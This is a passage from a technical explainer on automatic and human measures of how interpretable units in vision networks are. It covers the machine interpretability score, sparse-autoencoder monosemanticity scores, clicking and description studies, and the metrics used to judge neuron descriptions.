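$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

Writing *D* out in full shows what it compares:

$$D = \bigl[s(q^+, E^+) + s(q^-, E^-)\bigr] - \bigl[s(q^+, E^-) + s(q^-, E^+)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the total similarity when each query is paired with its own references, and the second is the total when the references are swapped. The negative images count as much as the positive ones.

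### DreamSim

Zimmermann and colleagues set *f* to DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023. DreamSim combines several vision networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Fu and colleagues took networks that others had already trained, for example by matching images to their captions, and trained them further to reproduce people's judgments of which images look alike. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

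The cosine makes the calculation simpler than it looks. Let $v(q)$ be the list for image *q*, scaled to length 1, and let $m^+$ and $m^-$ be the averages of the scaled lists for the positive and negative references. Then

$$D = \bigl(v(q^+) - v(q^-)\bigr) \cdot \bigl(m^+ - m^-\bigr).$$

*D* is large if the step from the negative query to the positive one points in the same direction as the step from the average negative reference to the average positive one. Averaging nine references keeps what they share and cancels part of what is specific to each, such as the background.

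This also makes the score quick to compute. A computer has to calculate each image's list only once and can then reuse it to score thousands of units. Zimmermann and colleagues report that scoring all of a model's units takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor.

### Fitting and checking the parameter

The MIS has one free parameter, α. Zimmermann and colleagues chose it using a random 5% of the 767 units in the IMI dataset, or about 38 units, so that the MIS would cover roughly the same range as the human scores. With only one parameter to adjust, the MIS can hardly have been tailored to the human answers. Changing α mostly stretches or compresses the scale and has little effect on which units rank highest.

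They report α = 0.16, but this value doesn't fit the formula. Suppose the deckchair has an average similarity of 0.42 to the positive references and 0.28 to the negative ones, while the lake has 0.27 and 0.38. Then

$$D = (0.42 - 0.28) - (0.27 - 0.38) = 0.14 + 0.11 = 0.25.$$

Both queries clearly match their own references, yet the formula gives $\sigma(0.16 \times 0.25) = 0.51$, barely better than guessing. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so *D* can't exceed 4 for any example, and no unit could score above $\sigma(0.64) = 0.65$. But Zimmermann and colleagues report averages of 0.80 to 0.91 for whole models and 0.99 for the best units.

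Dividing by 0.16 gives sensible results. The deckchair trial then has a probability of $\sigma(0.25 / 0.16) = 0.83$. The table shows how large *D*, if it were the same in every trial, would have to be under each reading to produce some of the reported scores.

| Reported score | *D* needed if 0.16 divides | *D* needed if 0.16 multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (lowest-scoring ResNet-50 units) | 0.06 | 2.3 |
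| 0.80 (lowest model average) | 0.22 | 8.7 |
| 0.91 (highest model average) | 0.37 | 14.5 |
| 0.99 (highest-scoring units) | 0.74 | 28.7 |

The workshop and NeurIPS versions both print a multiplication by 0.16, which is inconsistent with the reported scores. Most likely 0.16 is a divisor, often called a temperature, which is the same as multiplying by 6.25. Applying the printed formula with DreamSim will give scores close to 0.5 for nearly every unit. The ranking would be roughly right, but the scores would not be comparable with the published ones or with human accuracy.

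### Four invented units

To see how the MIS differs from an average over pairs of top images, suppose DreamSim gives a similarity of 0.45 for two images with a common theme and 0.25 for any other two images. The last column of the table is the average similarity between distinct positive references, which is the idea behind the interpretability index. The probabilities use 0.16 as a divisor.

| Positive references | Negative references | Δ(*q*⁺) | Δ(*q*⁻) | *D* | Probability | Average similarity of positive pairs |
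|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine striped things | Nine skies | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Five cats, four cars | Nine skies | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| No common theme | Nine skies | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| No common theme | No common theme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the positive query is a cat. It resembles five of the nine positive references, so its average similarity to them is (5 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.25) / 9 = 0.36.

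The polysemantic unit's MIS is only five points lower than the stripe unit's. The difference in average pair similarity is much larger, 0.34 compared with 0.45, where 0.25 would mean no theme. Both results are correct, because people can often predict the responses of a unit with two meanings. The MIS estimates how well they predict, while average pair similarity is closer to a measure of monosemanticity.

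The positive references for the unit in the third row have nothing in common, yet the unit scores 0.78 because its negative query clearly belongs with the skies. The formula builds in the same elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues found among participants.

### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS and HIS of the units in the IMI dataset. The two scores had a correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.94 when averaged over each model's units. The comparison covers 14 conditions, because the 2023 study tested two of its nine models in several settings.

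The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems. All nine models averaged about 80% on the easy task, so much of the variation presumably comes from the harder settings. The correlation may then partly show that less extreme queries are harder for both people and DreamSim. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the comparison with LPIPS and DISTS, an older similarity model based on VGG-16. Both predicted model averages about as well as DreamSim did, but they predicted the scores of single units much less accurately.

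For single units, the correlation between MIS and HIS was about 0.5 with LPIPS, 0.7 with DISTS and 0.80 with DreamSim. Whether 0.80 is good depends on how high the correlation could have been, since no score can predict the chance variation in the HIS. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor of the units' true scores would reach with the measured ones. If the true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$ and the chance errors one of $\sigma_E$, it is

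$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}.$$

For a unit that people get right 80% of the time, the chance error has a standard deviation of 0.07. If that were typical of all the units, and the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, the ceiling would be $0.10 / \sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.82$.

Zimmermann and colleagues also used a simulation to put the ceiling at 0.82. They write that they treated each unit's measured HIS as the probability of a correct answer, drew 30 random answers, and correlated the resulting scores with the MIS, repeating this 1,000 times. This procedure, as described, can't give a ceiling of 0.82, because the MIS correlates with the measured HIS at 0.80 and adding more noise to the HIS would lower that figure. They presumably correlated the simulated scores with the probabilities that generated them. If those probabilities were the measured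 scores, the ceiling is somewhat too high, because chance errors make the measured scores vary more than the true ones.

The figure of 0.82 is therefore rough, but the main conclusion seems sound: most of the remaining disagreement between the MIS and the human scores could be noise in the human scores. For the same reason, the IMI dataset can't show whether a new similarity model is better than DreamSim. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison would need more human answers.

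### A prediction made in advance

Predicting human answers before collecting them is a better test of the MIS. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for every unit of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, excluded the units that people had already seen, and selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The highest-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. The researchers then ran the 2-AFC task on these units with 236 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

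People were most accurate on the units with the highest MIS, least accurate on those with the lowest, and in between on randomly chosen units. The differences were statistically significant, and average human accuracy was close to the average MIS in each group. Across the new units, the correlation between human accuracy and MIS was 0.85.

This correlation doesn't show that the MIS predicts single units better than the 0.80 from the first comparison suggests. Choosing units only from the two ends of the scale makes a high correlation easier to get, since it may come mostly from the gap between the groups. Zimmermann and colleagues call the experiment a causal intervention, but they selected units without changing them. Still, the test is strong evidence that researchers can use the score to find the most and least understandable units in a network without participants.

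The score also works with explanations other than reference photographs. When Zimmermann and colleagues used feature visualizations instead and left α unchanged, the MIS had a correlation of 0.95 with human accuracy across models. Both measures were lower than with photographs.

### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have increased the need for automatic scores, because each one produces a large dictionary of new directions to check. SAEs are meant to produce monosemantic directions, so the scores designed for them measure the coherence of the images that activate each direction.

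*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score. A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers. The score is the average cosine similarity between these lists, weighted so that images that activate the unit strongly count for more. If, for illustration, the weight of a pair were the product of its two activations, a pair with activations of 10 and 10 would count 100 times as much as a pair with activations of 1 and 1. Unlike the interpretability index, the score doesn't need a cut-off after the top five images.

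Pach and colleagues report that the score agreed with human perception in a large study. The score was higher for SAEs with sparser activations and larger dictionaries, and highest for Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, show that the MonoSemanticity score depends heavily on the encoder. In some encoders, the vectors for all images point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, compared with 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, which were both trained on images and text together. The score followed the same order in every configuration they show for this comparison, with CLIP highest and DINOv3 lowest, regardless of which model the SAE came from. A score of 0.5 would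 therefore be unusually high with DINOv3 but ordinary with CLIP.

This problem affects the MIS less because the MIS uses differences. If an encoder adds 0.4 to the similarity of every pair, the 0.4 cancels in Δ(*q*). The encoder still affects how large the differences are, so a researcher who replaces DreamSim would need to refit α.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score. It draws on the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that people judge the similarity of two objects by the features they share and the features only one of them has. Here the features are the entries of the SAE's own dictionary. The score for one entry *k* takes four steps:

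1. Count an entry as active for an image if its value exceeds its average over the SAE's training images.
2. Collect all test images for which entry *k* is active.
3. Draw up to 1,000 random pairs of these images and compare the sets of active entries, $B_i$ and $B_j$.
4. Average the similarity of the pairs.

Tversky's general formula has separate weights for the features found only in the first object and those found only in the second. Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1, which gives

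$$\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}.$$

This is the IoU that Network Dissection uses, except that it compares sets of dictionary entries instead of sets of pixels. Suppose entry *k* responds to birds' wings. Two photographs of birds might each have 20 active entries and share 8 of them, including those for beaks and feathers, so their similarity is 8 / 32 = 0.25. Two images that also have 20 active entries each but share only entry *k* would have a similarity of 1 / 39 ≈ 0.03.

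Filus and Pokuciński tested the Tversky score on SAEs for DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, with 18 configurations for each model. For DINOv3, where anisotropy hardly affects the MonoSemanticity score, the rank correlation between the two scores exceeded 0.75 in 16 of the 18 configurations. The correlation varied more for CLIP. In one case of disagreement, a direction in DINOv3 that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had a lower Tversky score than a direction that responded to islands and musical instruments (0.05 compared with 0.12), but a higher MonoSemanticity score.

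These tests compare the Tversky score with other computed measures, not with human answers. A direction's score also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If many other entries respond to general properties such as brightness, two bright images will count as similar even if they have little else in common.

### Whether similar images make a unit understandable

All these scores are based on the assumption that people can understand a unit if the images that activate it are similar overall. The assumption fails for units that detect an abstract feature in otherwise different images. A stripe unit may respond to a shirt, a zebra and a shop awning. Most people would see the stripes, but the shirt and the zebra share few other features, so the Tversky score would be low. The high-low frequency detectors in GoogLeNet are a harder case, because fine detail next to blurry texture can occur in a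 photograph of almost anything.

A person can search nine different photographs for the one thing they share, whereas DreamSim measures similarity the same way for every unit, whatever the other references show. Suppose a shared feature raises the similarity between positive images by only 0.04, and the negative images have no common theme. Then *D* = 0.04, and the probability is $\sigma(0.04 / 0.16) = 0.56$, although a person who noticed the feature could answer every trial correctly.

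Units like this can't be very common in the IMI dataset, or the MIS would predict human accuracy less well. But there could easily be a few, even with a correlation of 0.80. A researcher who discards all units with a low MIS may therefore lose some that people could understand after careful study. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest computing the score with a vision-language model, which might also describe in words what the images share. Such a model could perhaps search for an abstract feature more as a person does.

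The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction. A feather detector whose top images all show birds will get a high MIS even if everyone mistakes it for a bird detector.

### Biases shared with the scored network

DreamSim is built from vision networks, which may detect features that people overlook. If a unit responds to a fine texture that people can barely see, and DreamSim's networks are also sensitive to it, the unit's top images would count as similar and the unit would get a high MIS, although participants could only guess. The further training on human judgments should reduce this risk, but those judgments concerned the similarity of whole images rather than the behaviour of single units.

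The risk is probably greatest for networks that resemble those inside DreamSim. The IMI dataset includes two CLIP models, and the close agreement across models suggests that neither score is greatly inflated. But Zimmermann and colleagues later scored 835 models, and human answers are available for only a few of them. A small bias in favour of one family of models could matter there, because the model averages differ by at most 0.11.

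*DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons, partly guards against a similar problem when testing verbal explanations. It first chooses one concept for each unit, using SigLIP2-Base to estimate how strongly the concept is present in each image. A larger model, SigLIP2-SO400M, then makes the same estimate for new images, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations. Using a separate model for the test keeps errors specific to the first model from raising the score. However, the two models belong to the same family and may well share some biases.

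### Faults of the human task

Zimmermann and colleagues validated the MIS against the 2-AFC task, so its agreement with people's answers can't reveal faults in the task itself. If people solve some trials by elimination, a score that also benefits from elimination will match their answers better than one that measures only what the positive images share. For example, the lowest-scoring ResNet-50 units have an average MIS of 0.59, about the same as the 60% accuracy that people reached with uninformative positive references, so that score may reflect little or no understanding of what activates the units.

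The MIS also normally uses the most extreme images. *Beyond Top Activations* criticises human evaluations of automatic explanations for the same habit, arguing that it makes the results unreliable. This is easier to fix with a computed score, because harder trials require no extra human testing. Zimmermann and colleagues computed a version of the MIS with queries at the 2nd and 98th percentiles of activation. Klindt and colleagues varied the difficulty of their simulated task and found that accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme, as it did for people. The correlation in *DUNE* goes further by covering a unit's activations on new images in general.

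*Beyond Top Activations* keeps human participants but reduces the cost. It chooses the most informative images to show people and combines their ratings with a statistical model that allows for errors. It reports that choosing images this way reduces the number needed by a factor of about 13, and that the statistical model reduces the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they lower the cost about 40-fold. For millions of units, this is still far more expensive than a similarity model, but it could supply the additional human answers needed to validate the MIS further.

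### Training a network on the score

Zimmermann and colleagues open their paper by observing that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". One could reward a network for a high MIS during training, much as Leavitt and Morcos rewarded or penalised class selectivity. Zimmermann and colleagues did not do this, and they leave to future research a differentiable approximation of the score, which would make it possible.

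The MIS is difficult to use as a training objective because training adjusts weights by computing how a small change in each one would affect the loss. The similarities in the MIS come from DreamSim, so the scored network's weights affect the score only by determining which images rank at the top and bottom. A very small change in the weights usually leaves the ranking and the score unchanged, so the computation doesn't show how to adjust them. A score that weights all images by their activation, as the MonoSemanticity score does, would be easier to use in this respect, because activations change smoothly with the weights.

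Even if the technical problem were solved, a network's score could rise without the network becoming easier to understand. In the invented example, a unit whose positive images have no common theme scores 0.50 if its negative images have none either, but 0.78 if they all show skies. Training might therefore make units reliably inactive for one recognisable kind of image while they still respond positively to a mixture of others. It might also favour units that respond to simple colours, which are easy to predict but reveal little about how the network recognises objects.

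Zimmermann and colleagues themselves warn that researchers could design models that score extremely well on the metric while people still don't understand how the models reach their decisions, and that a high score could then create unjustified trust. The metric's correlation with human answers would be weak evidence that people understand such models, because it comes from networks that nobody had trained to score well. After such training, researchers would need to test the units with people again, preferably using a different task from the one the score imitates.

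## Whether people can locate or name what a unit detects

Colin and colleagues used two tasks instead of the 2-AFC task, and neither has a wrong image that participants can rule out. To measure what they call localizability, they asked participants to click where they thought a feature appeared in a new photograph. To measure what they call semanticity, they asked participants to describe the feature in their own words.

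### What the participants saw

The units in this study are SAE directions, not the networks' own neurons. For each of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on the model's last representation of each image patch. Each SAE represents a patch using 38 entries from a dictionary of 7,680 (3,840 for the smallest model).

To get comparable features from all six models, the researchers added a simple ImageNet classifier to each and ran the same 559 photographs through it. For each photograph, they picked the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer, leaving out any feature active on more than 10% of patches. Some features were picked for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for the larger supervised model. Each feature therefore appeared in only one to three clicking trials on average, enough to compare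 models but not to score a single feature reliably.

Participants saw a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. About 440 people took part through the recruitment site Prolific. The analysis uses about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly and finished in a normal time.

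### Scoring a click

The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the clicked spot, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

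It is 1 for the hottest pixel, close to 0 for the coldest, and 0.5 for a pixel of average heat.

Suppose a feature responds to dogs' noses. Only a small area of the heatmap has high values, so the mean is higher than most pixels' values, say 80% of them, which makes $p_\mu = 0.8$. A participant who clicks on the muzzle, where the value is higher than at 95% of pixels, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.875. A click on the ear, where the value is higher than at 60% of pixels, scores 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375. For a feature that responds to half the picture, $p_\mu$ might be 0.5, and clicks at the same two percentiles would score 0.95 and 0.60.

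Colin and colleagues designed the formula to put chance at 0.5 for every feature, but it does this only in a limited sense. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its average score is

$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu.$$

This is 0.5 for the broad feature and 0.35 for the nose feature, so guessing lowers the score more on features that respond in a small area.

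People who don't understand a feature will probably click on the main object, which is often right, rather than at random. In Zimmermann's experiment with covered image regions, participants without an explanation were right 60% of the time. Running the clicking task without explanations would show how often such guesses are right.

### Scoring a description

Plausibility, one of the two semanticity scores, measures how well a description fits the images that activate the feature. Colin and colleagues cut a 96-by-96-pixel square around the point of highest activation in each of the nine photographs. They computed the cosine similarity between the description and each square using CLIP, which turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and averaged the nine results. Using squares instead of whole images favors more specific descriptions. For example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes"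 both scored 0.312 on whole images, but on the squares "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290.

Agreement measures how similarly different people describe a feature. The language model MPNet turns each description into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of descriptions of the feature. This requires several descriptions per feature, so Colin and colleagues collected about 900 descriptions for some 300 features in each model. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

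Four of the six models are foundation models, which are large models trained for use in many tasks. The table gives the average confidence and the median of each of the three scores.

| Model | Trained on | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
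| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B/16 is about the same size as the four foundation models and beats them on all three scores. The differences in plausibility are small in absolute terms but more substantial when measured from the chance level of 0.19, which is the average similarity between descriptions and images of different features. ViT-B/16 is 0.083 above this level and SigLIP is 0.063 above it, about a quarter less.

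The size of the localizability gap between models depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps made with another method, HSIC, ViT-B/16 still came first and SigLIP and DINOv2 last. But ViT-B/16's lead over CLIP shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6, and its lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 to 1.4. ViT-S/16 fell behind both CLIP and DINOv3. The evidence that people understand ViT-B/16's features better is therefore quite solid for the comparison with DINOv2 and SigLIP, but weaker for the comparison with CLIP and DINOv3.

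Plausibility has a similar weakness because CLIP is both the model used for scoring and one of the models scored. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images with texts. Among the five evaluated models of similar size, ViT-B/16 was always first and SigLIP always last. CLIP's rank was less stable, and was below both DINO models when BLIP was used for scoring.

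DINOv2 scored highest on confidence, by a small margin, but last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. People who study DINOv2's features may therefore feel confident that they understand them when they don't. At least when comparing models, confidence is a poor substitute for testing that understanding.

Across the six models, the correlations between localizability, plausibility and agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.84. Colin and colleagues suggest that one of the two tasks may be enough in future studies. This may be true for ranking models, though six models are few. It doesn't follow for single features, since people in the study located some features well but described them badly, and the reverse.

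### Names from a machine

MILAN, a system from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022), automatically describes what a unit detects. It learned from descriptions that people had written for the units of several networks. According to *DeViL* (2023), a later naming method, this dataset has over 50,000 descriptions. The annotators saw the 15 images that activated each unit most, with everything masked except the regions where the unit fired.

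MILAN looks for the description *s* that maximises

$$\log p(s \mid M) - \lambda \log p(s),$$

where *M* stands for the masked images, $p(s \mid M)$ is the probability that a person would describe them as *s*, and $p(s)$ is the probability that a person would use *s* for any unit at all. The second term works against vague descriptions. Suppose a unit's images show dogs' noses, and people would write "animals" with probability 0.10 and "dog noses" with probability 0.05. If people use "animals" for 2% of all units and "dog noses" for 0.1%, then with λ = 1 the scores are log 5 = 1.6 and log 50 = 3.9, and MILAN picks "dog noses".

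*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a long list fits each photograph in a set. It then records the unit's activation for every photograph and chooses the word whose pattern of scores is most similar to the pattern of activations.

Researchers can check a unit's generated name by comparing it with a person's description of the same unit. *DeViL* makes this comparison using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and reports an average of 0.362 for MILAN and 0.382 for its own method. But the person's description may be wrong. For a unit in AlexNet's conv5, the person wrote "green animals and plants" and MILAN generated "grass". Comparing the two texts can't show which description is better, but measuring the unit's response to a photograph of a green lizard on sand might.

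### A description as a prediction

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) argues that a description of a unit should tell us which images activate it and which don't. The paper represents the unit by a list of its activations $a_i$ on each image in a dataset, and the description by a list $c_i$ that records whether it fits each image. People, existing labels or another model can supply $c_i$. A metric then compares the two lists. The paper shows that 19 earlier evaluation methods fit this scheme, though many use different metrics.

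Some metrics treat each unit as either active or inactive for an image:

- **Recall** is the share of active images that fit the description.
- **Precision** is the share of images fitting the description that are active. In work on class selectivity the two words usually have the opposite meanings, because there the unit predicts the class.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all images for which the description and the unit agree.
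- **F1** is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

Other metrics can use graded values:

- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that a random active image fits the description better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half.
- **Inverse AUC** is the probability that a random image fitting the description activates the unit more than a random image that doesn't fit.
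- **Mean activation difference (MAD)** is the unit's average activation on images that fit the description minus its average on the rest.
- **Correlation** is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar c)^2}}.$$

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 photographs in a dataset show a dog, and a unit's activation is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Half of the dogs are small. Another 100 photographs show cats, rabbits and other pets. The table shows the scores for "dog", which is correct, "small dog", which is too narrow, and "pet", which is too broad.

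| Metric | "small dog" | "dog" | "pet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 1 | 0.990 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.997 | 1 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 0.995 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.70 |

"Pet" is wrong about half the images it covers, yet it has perfect recall and an almost perfect AUC. Its AUC barely drops because the other pets are only 100 of the 9,900 inactive images. "Small dog" misses half the images that activate the unit, yet its precision, inverse AUC and MAD are nearly the same as the correct label's. Accuracy stays high for both labels, since nearly all the images neither show a pet nor activate the unit. Only IoU, F1 and correlation are clearly lower for both.

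The weak metrics do better when the concept is common, but researchers can't assume it will be. SAEs in particular are designed so that each entry activates on only a few inputs.

AUC is also closely related to accuracy on the 2-AFC task. If the two query images were a random active image and a random inactive one, a participant who thought the unit detected pets would be right in 99.5% of trials. That score would show that the participant had learned something about the unit, but not whether they had identified the right concept.

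### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into tests. The Missing Labels Test removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random labels until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A metric should give a lower score after either change. They counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passed if the score dropped for more than 90% of units in both tests. They ran the tests on simulated units and on real ones from vision and language models.

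For real units, halving the labels lowered inverse AUC in only 53% of cases and MAD in 60%. Doubling them lowered AUC in 59% of cases and never lowered recall. Correlation dropped in more than 99% of cases in both tests. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The results were similar when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random labels with real broader and narrower categories, such as a class and its parent in a dictionary of concepts.

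Cosine similarity passed, but its ability to identify the right descriptions collapsed when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation, a change that the next layer of a network could easily cancel. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the mean first. It was also the best metric at picking the right descriptions for units with a known meaning, such as those in an output layer. These units may differ from hidden ones, so the ranking of the metrics that passed is less certain than the failures of the others.

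The choice of images matters as much as the metric. To save money, some studies compute the correlation on a sample made up half of the images that activate the unit most strongly and half of random images. For a unit that detects dogs, with 25 images in each half, the random half would contain no cat, rabbit or other non-dog pet 78% of the time, and the label "pet" would then get a perfect score. Correlation computed this way therefore fails the Extra Labels Test.

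Human studies usually go further and show raters only images that strongly activate the unit. This is cheap but measures only recall. The raters who accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels for AlexNet's conv5 units saw such images, so they could well have accepted "animal" for a dog detector. Plausibility has the same limitation, although CLIP may score a more specific description somewhat higher. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study that used a metric that passes both tests.

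### Testing descriptions on generated images

For a free-text description such as "a dog's wet nose", there may be no labelled photographs. *CoSy* therefore gives the description to a model that generates images. The procedure has three steps:

1. Generate images from the description, 50 in the published experiments.
2. Record the unit's average activation for each generated image, and for each image in a control set of ordinary photographs.
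3. Compute how often a generated image activates the unit more than a control image does, which is an inverse AUC. A second score is the MAD divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

Output units have known meanings, so they provide a simple check. In four networks trained on ImageNet, the correct class names got an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random class names got between 0.44 and 0.49. The networks responded similarly to generated images and real photographs of the same class, though slightly more strongly to the generated images.

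This shows that CoSy can distinguish a correct description from one unrelated to the unit. It works less well for partly correct descriptions, because both of its scores fail the Missing Labels Test. If our dog unit is described as "small dog", every generated image shows a dog and activates the unit, so the score is as high as for "dog". The procedure does not test for the large dogs that the description leaves out.

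Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this is hard to avoid with generated images. The control set may also contain images of dogs, which CoSy counts as lacking the concept. Penalizing a unit for responding to these images would penalize correct descriptions, so CoSy needs a metric that ignores those responses. One remedy is to measure precision with generated images and recall with human raters, then combine the two into an F1 score. Another is to have a separate model judge whether the description fits each image, including those in the control set. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to improve names over several rounds, still uses CoSy for evaluation despite its limits.

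### A poor description or a unit that is hard to describe

A low score can mean that the description is poor or that the unit is hard to describe. Let $Q(u, t)$ be the score of description *t* for unit *u* on some sound metric, and let *T* be the set of descriptions we are willing to consider, say all those of up to ten words. How describable the unit is can then be defined as

$$D(u) = \max_{t \in T} Q(u, t).$$

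The score of any one description is a lower bound on $D(u)$. A high score therefore shows that the unit is describable, but a low score doesn't show that it isn't, since a better description may exist. The length limit is necessary because a long enough description could list the images that activate the unit. Mu and Andreas encountered a mild form of this problem when longer formulas raised the IoU of units that hadn't changed.

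CoSy's comparison of naming methods shows the difference. INVERT, the third method in the table, picks names from a dataset's labels. The table gives average AUCs for 50 randomly chosen units near the end of each network.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

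How describable a network's units appear depends on the method used to label them. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect can describe the units of ResNet-50, at least by this lenient metric, although MILAN's results alone would suggest that those units were impossible to describe. The DINO model appears much less describable than ResNet-50 with INVERT, but equally describable with CLIP-Dissect. INVERT also has an advantage because it picks the label with the highest AUC, and CoSy then scores that label by AUC.

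MILAN's failure may be partly due to the image generator. MILAN often gives abstract descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a generator can't easily turn into a suitable picture, so a correct description could still get a low score. The generator may also contribute to low scores in early layers. In a ResNet-18, scores generally fell towards the early layers for all the methods tested, but in examples from the second of its four stages, the methods named complex objects for units that seem to detect simple patterns. We can't tell from the scores alone whether these units are hard to put into words, the methods describe them badly, or the generator draws the wrong thing.

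Researchers comparing naming methods should test them on the same units. To compare units, it is better to collect several descriptions of each and keep the best. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel similarly suggest taking the highest MIS over several kinds of explanation. Colin and colleagues instead measure semanticity, which reflects how well a typical participant describes a feature after a short look. A specialist with more time might do better, as happened with GoogLeNet's high-low frequency detectors.

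### Nameless units and wrong names

High-low frequency detectors would probably score high on localizability and low on agreement, since participants might click on the correct edge every time but then write "blurry background", "outline" and "fur". A low agreement score doesn't always mean that participants were confused, since two people may notice different but equally real aspects of a unit, and a polysemantic unit has several correct partial descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues reject comparing descriptions with a single "correct" text for this reason, and because some graphical patterns have no good verbal description.

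For most purposes, a wrong name for a unit is a bigger problem than no name, because people usually know when they can't name a unit, but a wrong name can pass every test that uses only strongly activating images. If a unit detects feathers and its top photographs all show birds, most participants will write "bird", so agreement and confidence will be high. Plausibility will also be high, since the squares cut from the photographs show parts of birds. The clicks will mostly be right too, because people looking for a bird will click on its body, which has feathers.

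A test over a whole dataset can expose the error. Say the unit is active for 200 of 10,000 photographs, of which 150 show birds with clearly visible feathers and 50 show feathers on pillows, hats and dusters. Another 150 photographs show birds too far away for their feathers to be visible, and these don't activate it. Of the 350 photographs that show a bird or activate the unit, 150 do both, so the description "bird" has an IoU of 150 / 350 = 0.43, while "feathers" scores 1.

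## From unit scores to a score for a whole model

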